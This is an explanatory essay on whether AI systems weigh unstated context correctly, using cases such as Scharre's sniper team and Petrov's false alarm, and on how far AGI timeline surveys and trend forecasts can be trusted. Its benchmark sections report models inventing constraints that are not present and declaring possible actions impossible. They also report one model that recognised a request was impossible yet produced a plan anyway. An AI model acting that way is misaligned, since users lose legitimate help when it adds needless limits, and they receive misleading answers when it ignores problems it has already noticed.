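Developers train a language model to predict text instead of giving it a list of relevant facts. Training adjusts billions of numbers inside the model, which determine how strongly each part of an input affects the output. If a user describes Dennett's room and asks for a plan, the words "bomb" and "wagon" can shape the answer directly. The model doesn't have to consider irrelevant details such as the colour of the walls first, so it avoids R2D1's paralysis.

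A language model may still give the wrong facts too much weight. Training rewards whatever predicts the text, and in most writing short distances go with walking. One would expect the car-wash error from a system that has learned this pattern well and applies it where it doesn't hold.

The old problems also reappear in the mistakes of language models. *ProRAC* (2025) examines errors that these models make when they work out the results of actions. Sometimes a model fails to notice that all the conditions for an action already hold, and sometimes it invents an extra condition and declares a possible action impossible. Training has removed the need to write the list, but only testing can show how well a particular model judges relevance.

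### The girl with the goats

Scharre described a case from his own service in a talk at the Carnegie Council, an American institute for ethics in international affairs. His Ranger sniper team had climbed a mountain near Afghanistan's border with Pakistan by night and found at sunrise that it had little cover. A girl of about five or six came out of a nearby village with a couple of goats and walked a long circle around the soldiers, watching them. The team later realised she had been reporting on them by radio. Taliban fighters arrived soon after she left, and the gunfight eventually forced the team to leave.

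| Fact | Who could have specified it beforehand | How it bore on shooting her |
|---|---|---|
| She was watching the team | Military lawyers, since scouting for fighters is a familiar way of joining in hostilities | Made her a lawful target, on Scharre's reading |
| She was using a radio | Military lawyers, but the soldiers had to recognise the sound | Strengthened the case that she was a scout |
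| She had goats with her | Nobody usefully, because both herders and scouts may have goats | Allowed an innocent explanation, though a weak one |
| She was five or six | Anyone who thought of it; Scharre says the law sets no minimum age for combatants | Weighed heavily against |
| She had probably been pressed into it | Nobody, because it concerned this particular girl | Weighed heavily against |
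| The team could stop and search a scout | Officers, although the team only worked this out afterwards | Offered a way to gain time without shooting |

The soldiers never discussed shooting her. Scharre thinks it would have been legal but wrong, and that a machine programmed to comply with the laws of war "would have killed this little girl". That slightly overstates the case, because the law permits attacks on people who take part in hostilities but doesn't require them. A machine programmed only to stay within the law could have held its fire. It would have killed her if it had also been programmed to attack every lawful target.

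A rule against shooting children would have worked in this case, but a programmer would have had to think of it in advance, choose an age, and decide what to do about a fourteen-year-old firing a rifle. An enemy who learned of the rule could send more children. The soldiers needed no such rule, and when they later discussed what to do next time, they found an option between shooting a scout and letting her go.

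A system could identify every fact in the table and still shoot if its goal was to protect the team at any cost. Understanding the context includes knowing that the girl's age matters, but how much it should matter is a moral judgement, and greater intelligence doesn't guarantee a good one.

### Petrov's five missiles

Petrov's decision in 1983 was mainly a factual judgment about whether the missiles on his screen existed. Other people could have written down several of the facts that helped him.

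| Fact | Who could have specified it beforehand | How it bore on the warning |
|---|---|---|
| The satellite system was new | Its engineers, who could have told crews to trust it less | Made a malfunction more likely |
| It showed only five missiles | Military planners, who could have estimated the size of a real first strike | Made an attack less likely |
| Ground radar detected nothing | Engineers, who could have required the two systems to agree | Made an attack less likely |
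| Sunlight was glinting off clouds | Engineers, if they had foreseen that the satellites would mistake it for launches | Caused the alarm, but did not figure in Petrov's reasoning |
| A mistake could kill a great many people | Anyone, but a rule would also have to weigh the cost of ignoring a real attack | Called for great care |

A program with the rule "report every launch the satellites detect" would have reported an American attack, and what happened next would have depended on Petrov's superiors. A program that required confirmation from ground radar would have reached the same conclusion as Petrov. Somebody could have written a rule that worked, so the case is weaker evidence against rules than people often take it to be.

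That rule has its own problems. Ground radar cannot detect a missile until it comes over the horizon, so waiting for confirmation uses up some of the few minutes available. A rule that treated five missiles as too few for a real attack would fail against an enemy who began with a small strike on the country's leaders. Petrov's reasoning had the same weaknesses, which helps explain why he put the odds at about even.

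A machine that dismissed every warning would have been right in 1983 too. To test whether a system judges warnings well, testers would also need to give it a scenario in which a trusted warning system detects hundreds of missiles and radar confirms them. Using only the original story has another flaw, because the story is famous and a language model may recall how it ended.

Scharre points out in the 80,000 Hours interview that nobody has training data for a surprise nuclear attack, and that nobody can check whether a system that reports a 70% chance of one is right. Writers can invent attacks, but a high score on those would mostly show that the system's judgments match the writers'. Collecting more reports may not help either. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system called VRYAN to predict an American attack from signs such as the amount of blood held in blood banks. KGB officers had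 an incentive to file reports, and much of what they filed was worthless.

He would rather have AI make the best case that an alarm is false. The system might suggest that someone has loaded a training tape, or that a country has launched a research rocket, and people could then check. This would use a model's broad knowledge without relying on the model to judge which fact is decisive.

### Whether correct behaviour is enough

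Some philosophers would object that none of these tests measures understanding. John Searle made the best-known argument for this view in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). He imagines himself locked in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese, which he can't read. He uses the rules to match the characters by shape and passes back answers as good as a native speaker's, but he still understands no Chinese. He concludes that no computer understands anything merely because it runs a program.

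According to the systems reply, Searle is only one component of the room, like a single part of a brain, and the whole system of man, rules and paper understands Chinese. Searle answers that he could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors, so that he contained the whole system, and he still would not understand Chinese. Defenders of the reply respond that the memorised program might understand Chinese even if the man running it does not. Experiments cannot settle the dispute, because both sides agree on everything the room does.

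Emily Bender and Alexander Koller brought the dispute to language models in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They define meaning as the relation between words and what people use them to communicate, which usually concerns something outside language. They argue that a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning because it has access only to the words. In their thought experiment, an octopus taps an undersea cable between two people on separate islands and learns the patterns in their messages well enough to impersonate one of them. When a bear attacks the other person, who asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, the octopus has no useful answer because it has never encountered anything like sticks or bears.

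Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill reply in *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022) that much of a word's meaning lies in how its concept relates to other concepts, and that text contains a lot of information about those relations. Kenneth Li, Aspen Hopkins and colleagues supplied experimental evidence in *Emergent World Representations* (2022). They trained a small model only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. They could then read the position of the pieces from the model's internal activity, and when they altered that activity, the model's predicted moves changed to match the altered board. This shows that training on sequences of symbols can produce a usable model of what the symbols describe. Othello is much simpler than a battlefield, however, so the result doesn't establish that large models can represent an entire battlefield. Many current models also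 learn from images, which weakens the premise that they learn only from text.

Most of Searle's argument doesn't matter to someone who only needs reliable decisions. He assumes that the room always answers correctly, and an officer with such a room would have no practical complaint about its decisions. Whether a machine has experiences may still matter to other questions, such as who deserves blame and whether a machine should be allowed to decide who dies.

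Bender and Koller's octopus matters more because an officer would notice its failure. It handles familiar messages well but an unfamiliar emergency badly, and testers can check whether a system behaves the same way. How a system reaches its answers also matters where testing is impossible. If nobody can try out a warning system on real attacks, confidence in it has to come partly from knowing which facts its output depends on.

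### Winograd schemas and the third wave

For several years, the leading test of common sense in machines was the Winograd Schema Challenge, which consisted of pairs of sentences. Hector Levesque, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern proposed it in 2012, building on an example by the computer scientist Terry Winograd. In a typical schema, the machine must decide what "it" refers to in "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big." Changing "big" to "small" changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase. Grammar alone can't determine the answer, so Levesque and colleagues hoped that only a system with knowledge of the world could answer both versions.

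At a competition in 2016, the best program got 58% right, not far above guessing. By 2019, researchers using trained language models had passed 90% on the standard set of 273 problems, but few of them concluded that machines now had common sense. A system could solve some of the problems by simple association. If a racing car passes a school bus because "it" was going fast, a system can pick the car just because "racing car" and "fast" often occur together. Yanai Elazar and colleagues found in *Back to Square One* (2021) that models did much worse when they earned credit only for answering both sentences in a pair correctly.

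The US military's research agency, DARPA, presented contextual understanding as the next stage of AI. In 2017 John Launchbury, who ran its information technology office, divided AI into three waves. In the first, experts wrote rules by hand. In the second, systems learned statistical patterns from large amounts of data. Launchbury called these systems statistically impressive but individually unreliable, and showed one that had captioned a picture of a baby with a toothbrush as a boy with a baseball bat. He called the third wave "contextual adaptation". Its systems would build models of how things in the world work, use them to handle new situations after seeing few examples, and explain their decisions.

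Specialists in military AI describe the second wave's weakness in similar terms. In *Policy Roundtable*, by Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues, the engineer Missy Cummings describes an image classifier that mistook ordinary road vehicles in unusual positions for things such as a punching bag, a parachute and a bobsled. She concludes that systems of this kind would be extremely unreliable in war, where new situations are normal.

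General-purpose models don't fit neatly into Launchbury's scheme. Developers build them with second-wave methods, yet the models can learn a task from one or two examples and give reasons for their answers. They can also learn unfamiliar games, as GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show. But the reasons a model gives may not be the ones that produced its answer, so they can't replace tests of its decisions.

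### What current models do with unstated facts

The car-wash question became a popular test in February 2026. Opper AI, a software company, tested it on 53 models, and only five answered correctly every time. *BrainBench* (2026) notes that a single question can't show how broad a weakness is. It also can't distinguish a model that recommends driving because the car has to be at the car wash from one that always recommends driving.

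Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, designed a test that can. They wrote 100 pairs of everyday scenarios. In one version of each, an unstated constraint rules out the tempting option. In the other, a small edit removes the constraint. Changing "couch" to "lamp", for example, can make it sensible to walk home with a purchase. Five people judged every version, and the researchers kept only pairs for which the judges largely agreed and the edit reversed the preferred answer. Ten models then chose between the two options, seven times per version. The score is:

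S = P(cautious option | constraint present) − P(cautious option | constraint absent)

The cautious option is the one the constraint requires, such as driving. A model that always drives or always walks scores 0, and a perfect model scores 1.

| Model or group | Cautious option when constraint present | Cautious option when constraint absent | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
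| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 96% | 12% | 0.84 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 17% | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 99% | 19% | 0.80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 23% | 0.71 |
| Qwen3-32B | 90% | 25% | 0.65 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87% | 24% | 0.64 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |

The best models come close to the human raters, and one slightly exceeds them, which is a much better result than the viral question suggested. Opus 4.6 never missed a constraint, so it would have looked perfect on a test without the second version of each scenario, but it applied constraints that weren't there in 18% of trials. Models also struggle when an object has to be at the destination. When asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres fitted to a car, they chose to drive only 46% of the time on average.

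The test covers only everyday choices in English between two given options, while an officer also has to think of the options. The human score is inflated because the same people's ratings decided which pairs stayed in. Li and colleagues used models as they stood in July 2026, so the results don't include Astra.

In a separate experiment on how seven models with publicly available weights reached their answers, they varied the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and measured how strongly each model favoured walking. The preference for walking faded with distance much as it did for a trip to a coffee shop, whereas distance would have made no difference if the need to bring the car had determined the answer. That need only made driving a more likely answer. Six models preferred walking at short range and switched to driving between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The seventh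 got the answer right largely because it showed little preference for walking even to a coffee shop 10 metres away.

Anyone who asked that model only about the car wash would think it understood the problem. Someone buying a system for a high-stakes task could make the same mistake. An air-defence system that holds fire on a friendly aircraft may have recognised it or may simply tend not to fire, and the buyer would find out which only when an enemy missile came in.

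*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) uses harder material. Its benchmark has 1,145 requests that each involve something impossible, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or using a lighter 50 metres under water. The requests also include numbers and details that invite calculation. A model passes if it identifies the problem and declines to produce a plan. Of the 12 models tested, Claude Opus 4.7 did best with 54.8%, GPT-5.5 got 45.5%, and eight scored below 30%. Models failed more often on requests that contained more numbers.

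These scores do not estimate how often models fail in ordinary use, because the researchers rewrote requests until a strong model failed and kept the versions that caused failure. Every request also contains an impossibility, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often a model would object to a sound plan. Its most useful finding is that a model can identify a problem without acting on it. GLM-5.1, a Chinese model, recognised the impossibility but complied anyway in 44% of cases, more often than it refused. Models usually answered correctly when Wu and colleagues asked about the underlying facts without the distracting task. A military system would fail in the same way if it noted a friendly signal in its reasoning and fired anyway.

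The two groups disagree about how easy this is to fix. Wu and colleagues report that a few added instructions substantially reduce the problem without any retraining. Li and colleagues tried three kinds of instruction on four models and found a reliable but small gain in only one of the twelve combinations. They also told DeepSeek R1 to imagine that the most prominent resource or place in the prompt was unavailable. It still identified real constraints but began to report ones that didn't exist, and its score fell from 0.84 to about 0.53. Both results could be right, because instructions that make a model more likely to report a problem help on a benchmark where every case has one. Li and colleagues' paired result is the better guide for delegated decisions, since real cases include some with a constraint and some without.

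Automated grading can hide the same error. Li and colleagues told GPT-5.4 which constraint each scenario was about, then had it grade other models' answers. Where the edit had removed the constraint, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers as wrong. When given only the question and the correct answer, it graded 480 responses without a mistake.

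## When scientists expect AGI, and how far the forecasts can be trusted

The claim that many scientists expect AGI within about two decades (by about 2046, counting from late 2026) comes mainly from surveys that asked AI researchers when the chance of AGI would reach 50%. Their answers differed by more than 50 years depending on how the survey described the event. Other forecasters have since named years as early as 2027.

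### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has run the largest of these surveys. It asks about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Those tasks include plumbing and surgery, so HLMI is a stricter standard than most definitions of AGI, which leave out physical work.

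AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023 for its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), and 1,714 of them gave forecasts for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the paper on the results, combines their forecasts into a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047. AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026. The new combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2042, five years earlier than before.

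According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in six leading AI venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after the group removed people it had invited by mistake. AI Impacts suspects that it reached too few researchers at the leading AI companies, which now publish less in those venues.

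Including those missing researchers might have produced an earlier date. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 91% of Anthropic's staff but only 39% of US adults expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. The staff see unreleased models, but they also chose to work at an AI company and they gain from its success, so better information may not explain the whole difference.

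A survey sample can also include too many enthusiasts. In 2012 and 2013 the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked when machines would be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. The median estimate for when this would have a 50% chance of happening was between 2040 and 2050. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) points out that only 29 of the 170 respondents were among the leading experts Müller and Bostrom had approached. The largest group, 72 people, came from a conference on AGI and had been the most likely to reply.

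The age of the latest AI Impacts answers is a bigger problem. Participants gave them in December 2024, when none had seen GPT-5, let alone GPT-6 Astra. The 2042 date was made public only recently, but it is based on answers that are almost two years old.

### All tasks or all occupations

AI Impacts asked some respondents about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and others about "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The second group gave much later dates.

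| Survey | Even odds for all tasks (HLMI) | Even odds for all occupations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The gap is hard to defend. A machine that can do every task a nurse does can presumably do a nurse's job, so full automation should arrive at about the same time as HLMI. The gap also appeared in the first survey. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on that survey, reports 352 responses and an average forecast of 122 years until all occupations are automated.

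*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* discusses several possible reasons. People may think of an occupation as more than a collection of tasks. Respondents were supposed to consider what would be feasible rather than what employers would adopt, and to ignore jobs such as jury service in which being human is itself an advantage, but some may have thought about adoption anyway. The HLMI question, unlike the occupations question, also included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption.

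The order of the questions may matter more. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Anyone who has just thought of the hardest job is likely to give a late date for all jobs, whereas the HLMI group could answer without thinking of a hard task. AI Impacts could test this explanation by asking people to name the hardest task before they estimate the date of HLMI. Portfolio reports that the authors still do not know why the gap is so large.

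Forecasts also change with the wording of the question when the event is defined the same way. The surveys asked half the respondents for the years by which the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half received fixed dates and gave a probability for each. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) gives the raw answers on HLMI from 2023. The median respondent in the first group expected even odds in 20 years, or about 2043. In the second group, the median probability was 30% at 20 years and reached 50% only at 40 years, or about 2063.

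Adamczewski also combined the task and occupation answers into one forecast, with a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He has only moderate confidence that combining them is an improvement, and very low confidence in his choice to use medians instead of averaging the probabilities, as AI Impacts did. The wide range of expert opinion depends less on these choices. For 2048, a quarter of the experts put the chance below 1% and another quarter put it above 60%.

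He found that people reported the HLMI date far more often than the date for occupations. So "within about two decades" is a fair summary of the answers to one question in the survey. On this evidence, many scientists expect AGI by 2046, but whether most do depends on how the question is worded.

Respondents may not pay close attention to definitions. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) covers a 2019 survey in which machines only had to outperform the median paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks, a lower bar than the 2016 survey's requirement of every task. The forecast still reached even odds in 2060, almost the same year as in the 2016 survey.

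### An expert panel and the arithmetic of its median

The non-profit Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys a group of experts and a separate group of superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events in many fields. In the 2025 round described in LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts and 58 superforecasters took part. Only 63 of the experts were computer scientists, while 97 came from policy think tanks.

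The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters about AGI between 20 April and 11 May 2026. According to Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, AGI meant AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives a median chance of 80% that AGI arrives before 2100. Assuming it does, the experts' median year is 2050 and the superforecasters' is 2047.

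It is easy to misread 2050 as the year of even odds. The experts' overall chance for that year is lower:

P(AGI by 2050) = P(AGI before 2100) × P(by 2050, if before 2100) = 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4

That is a 40% chance by 2050 and slightly less by 2046. The overall chance would reach 50% only when the conditional chance reached 62.5% (0.5 ÷ 0.8), in some year after 2050. The two published figures are not enough to work out which year.

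The 40% is itself approximate, because the two medians may belong to different people. A panel of three shows how this can go wrong:

| Panelist | AGI before 2100 | By 2050, if before 2100 | By 2050 overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 30% | 30% |
| B | 80% | 80% | 64% |
| C | 40% | 50% | 20% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 30% |

Multiplying the first two medians gives 40%, but the median panelist's overall forecast is 30%. The multiplication would be exact if the panelists ranked in the same order in both columns, because the same person would then have the median answer in each. The orders are probably similar, since people who think AGI is likely also tend to think it is near. So 40% is probably close, but only the individual answers could confirm it.

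The panel is clearly more cautious than the AI Impacts respondents, who gave HLMI even odds by 2042. The definitions do not explain the difference, because HLMI got the earlier date despite being harder to achieve. It covers physical work and every task, while LEAP's AGI allows exceptions. LEAP's mixture of professions and the wording effects in the AI Impacts survey may account for part of the difference.

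LEAP also asks whether most panelists will agree that AGI exists, which is slightly different from whether it will exist. The institute has had to correct its reporting of a similar question before. It first reported a 23% probability of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. After criticism, recorded in the discussion of *Introducing LEAP*, it changed the wording to say that the average expert thought 23% of panelists would choose the rapid scenario as the best match. An expert who was certain that progress would be moderate, but expected 23% of colleagues to choose the rapid scenario, could have given the same answer.

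### Shorter forecasts and individual scientists

Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts, had much earlier dates in late July 2026. About 1,800 forecasters gave August 2028 for "weakly general AI", which must pass a simple Turing test, a Winograd test and a school mathematics exam, and learn an old video game. About 1,900 gave October 2032 for the "first general AI system". That question adds a tougher Turing test and requires the system to direct a robot to assemble a model car. Passing either set of tests is much easier than doing every task or every occupation, which explains some of the gap from the AI Impacts dates. Metaculus users also choose which questions to answer. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, reports central estimates in the 2030s both for prediction markets and for models that project from computing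 power.

A recent poll of researchers produced even earlier dates. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that the publication Cybernews questioned 103 authors of AI papers between 1 and 9 October 2026. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those in its training. Of the respondents, 22.3% thought AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five. In total, 66% thought AGI was already here or would be by about 2031. Yet 52.4% of respondents thought AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough. The sample is too small to set against the AI Impacts surveys, but unlike them, the poll was taken after Astra's release.

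Well-known scientists have mostly given ranges. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said in May 2023 that he expected AI to surpass human intelligence in 5 to 20 years, "without much confidence". Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of the field, gave a similar range that year. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in April 2025 that AGI was 5 to 10 years away. Together, these ranges cover 2028 to 2043.

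Some sceptics of the AI industry's forecasts still expect AGI within two decades, so the disagreement over timing is smaller than the tone of the debate suggests. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, was arguing against the industry's optimists when he told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, disagrees about the method. In September 2026 he told the French publication Alliancy that language models are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. If he is right, the recent progress of those models is poor evidence for when AGI will arrive.

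Some forecasts are too vague to check. The investor Nathan Benaich ended the predictions in his *State of AI Report 2026* with "AGI 2027". Lee notes that Benaich scores his own predictions every year and judged two of the previous ten correct, five partly correct and three wrong. The "AGI 2027" prediction doesn't define AGI, so he will have to choose a definition after the fact to score it.

### Old predictions and recent surprises

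Early AI researchers had a poor record of predicting progress in their field. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two of its founders, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. Deep Blue beat the reigning champion 39 years later. In *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965), Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do, but in 1985 they were still far from that.

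Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined whether such errors were typical in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). Their database held 257 predictions about AI, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third of those put it 15 to 25 years after the prediction. That range is suspicious because it is near enough to interest people, but the forecaster may have retired before anyone can check. They also concluded that experts' predictions looked much like those of non-experts.

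Katja Grace of AI Impacts later traced the comparison between experts and non-experts to a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed with her. This removes the study's best evidence that experts have no special knowledge of the subject. The cluster of dates is also weaker evidence than it looks, because almost two thirds of the predictions fell outside it and people who volunteer a date publicly are probably more excited about AI than those who don't.

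AI Impacts has asked researchers nearly the same question in four surveys, which provide a separate test. If researchers always expected AGI in 20 years, the predicted date would get a year later every year. Instead, the predicted wait for HLMI fell from 45 years in 2016 to 37 in 2022, 24 in 2023 and 18 in 2024. The latest figure is within Armstrong and Sotala's window, but researchers reached it by shortening their forecasts.

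The steady movement of the forecasts in one direction is another reason for caution about them. Forecasters who have taken all the evidence into account should not be able to predict the direction of their next revision, because if they could, they should already have made it. Four surveys are too few to be sure, but the respondents seem to have reacted slowly to progress.

Forecasters have also underestimated recent AI progress on specific tasks. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on catastrophic risks with 169 forecasters. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). AI systems reached that standard in July 2025.

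In another case, AI progress overtook a forecast within weeks. For AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025), 421 people made predictions between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. One question concerned FrontierMath, a set of original problems that can occupy expert mathematicians for hours or days. In December 2024, OpenAI reported that its o3 model had scored 24%. According to *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*, this already beat the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who had answered before the announcement.

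In October 2026, Todd (2026) scored a wider set of forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, including his own as a member of LEAP. He had expected AI to reach 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, more than most panelists did, but it reached 94% by September. Most forecasters thought AI would complete three-hour tasks 80% of the time by the end of 2026, and it did so in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of the year, and the two companies passed $100 billion by July.

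The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. The median respondent in AI Impacts' December 2024 survey expected AI to solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. OpenAI announced a solution to one of them in September 2026. Nobody has yet formally validated it, but Todd adds that AI had solved hundreds of other open problems by October.

Some forecasts were accurate, and others were too early. Most forecasters expected AI to have little effect on economic growth or employment by 2026, and Todd agrees that they were right. The leaders of AI companies expected progress somewhat too soon, and he suggests reading their "six months" as six to eighteen. The biggest surprises came in mathematics and programming, where people can check answers and developers can train models on the results. Tasks such as deciding whether a radar contact is a friendly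 aircraft provide much less of this feedback. The recent errors are therefore a good reason to expect more surprises in checkable work, but a weaker reason to move every AGI date earlier by the same amount.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which organised the panel, says in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. The panel's 2050 date may therefore be too late.

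### Forecasting from trends

Some forecasters measure how fast AI is improving and extend the line. Many of them use METR's time horizons. METR assembles tasks, mostly in software, and has skilled people do many of them so that it knows how long they take. It then runs an AI model on the same tasks and fits a curve to its successes and failures:

P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here t is the time a skilled person needs for the task, β sets how sharply the success rate falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the formula gives 50%, so the horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. The horizon measures difficulty by how long people take, and the model itself may finish a two-hour task in five minutes.

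In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR gave GPT-4, released in March 2023, a time horizon of 3.5 minutes and GPT-5, released in August 2025, one of 214 minutes. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours in the spring of 2026, and the strongest models in METR's November results reached about a working week. The horizon doubled every 196 days when measured from 2019, but every 89 days when measured from 2024. In the November results, the doubling time was about 3.6 months (110 days).

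The forecast depends heavily on where the trend line starts. A working week is about 40 hours and a working year about 2,000, so going from week-long to year-long tasks takes a fiftyfold increase, or 5.6 doublings. AI would reach year-long tasks in the summer of 2028 if each doubling takes 3.6 months, or at the end of 2029 if each takes 196 days. Both dates are much earlier than the survey medians, but they are not forecasts of AGI, because they cover only tasks with a clear specification and a way to score the result.

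The longest horizons are the least reliable. In May 2026 METR warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with its existing tasks. To find the task length at which a model succeeds 50% of the time, METR needs tasks that the model often fails as well as tasks that it often completes. Very long tasks are scarce because someone has to write them and skilled people have to spend days or weeks doing them, so METR estimates some of the human times instead. When a model completes nearly every task, the result depends on a handful of long ones, and adding or removing a few can change it by hours. The result also depends on assumptions in the curve-fitting. When METR corrected its method in March 2026, its estimates for recent models fell by up to 20%.

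A 50% success rate is far too low for a high-consequence task, and the formula implies that tasks must be much shorter for a model to succeed more reliably. If β is set to 1 for illustration, a model with a 40-hour horizon succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take a person ten hours. For a 99% success rate, the task can take a person no more than about 24 minutes, and for 99.9%, no more than 2.4 minutes. METR's data cannot confirm the curve at such extremes, so these figures are illustrations rather than predictions of any model's performance. They do show that a model with a horizon of one working week could still make frequent mistakes on much shorter tasks.

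*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) measured AI progress on more than 6,000 text-based tasks from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations, using over 60,000 evaluations from workers with experience of such tasks. In the second quarter of 2024, models succeeded about 60% of the time on tasks that take a person an hour and a half. By the third quarter of 2025, they succeeded more than 70% of the time. If that trend continues, models will succeed 88 to 97% of the time on most text-based tasks by 2030.

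METR's best model of early 2025 had a horizon of only an hour, so models seem to have been better at ordinary office tasks in 2024 than at METR's software tasks a year later. The standard for the office tasks was lower, since Mertens and colleagues counted work of minimally sufficient quality. A horizon therefore applies only to a particular model on a particular kind of task, and METR's figures can't be assumed to hold for intelligence analysis or command without new measurements. Even in the forecast for 2030, models fail between 3 and 12 of every hundred tasks.

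The detailed forecast with the earliest dates comes from the AI Futures Project, a small research group that has changed its dates several times. The changes are harder to follow because its members forecast different stages on the way to AGI and beyond.

| Date of forecast | Event | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | AGI, in the scenario *AI 2027* | 2027 |
| December 2025 | AI that can take over an AI company's programming | May 2031 |
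| February 2026 | AGI | 2029 to 2032 |
| April 2026 | AI that can take over an AI company's programming | 2028, according to the group's head, Daniel Kokotajlo |
| August 2026 | AI that can replace all human AI researchers | Even odds before 2029, according to Kokotajlo |
| November 2026 | AI that can replace all human AI researchers | Probably 2027 |

一色 (2026) reports the December figure in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* and attributes the delay to a new model that accounted for limits on electricity, data centres and chips. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reports that two months later the group itself assessed that progress had run at about two thirds of the pace in *AI 2027*.

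Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) returned to a forecast of 2027 in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November. Members of the group give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Their main reason was a METR report on Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, though it would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, from which Lifland and colleagues calculate a speed-up of 1.7 times due to AI.

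They then made the forecast in several ways. Extending the recent improvement in AI's research judgement in a straight line gave July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI has automated gave late 2027, and staff reports of how much AI helps them gave mid-2028. The group also took its existing computer model of AI progress and kept only the runs that matched METR's estimate, which gave February 2027.

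These methods give similar results, but they share much of their evidence. Most of it concerns one company, and some comes from that company's own reports. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 times by November was below 4% in even the most aggressive version of the group's model. Either the model was badly wrong or METR's estimate is too high. If the true figure is at the bottom of METR's range, the speed-up is much less surprising. Lifland and colleagues call their analysis of what went wrong highly preliminary and warn that the modelling may contain errors, although they doubt that any would overturn the main conclusion.

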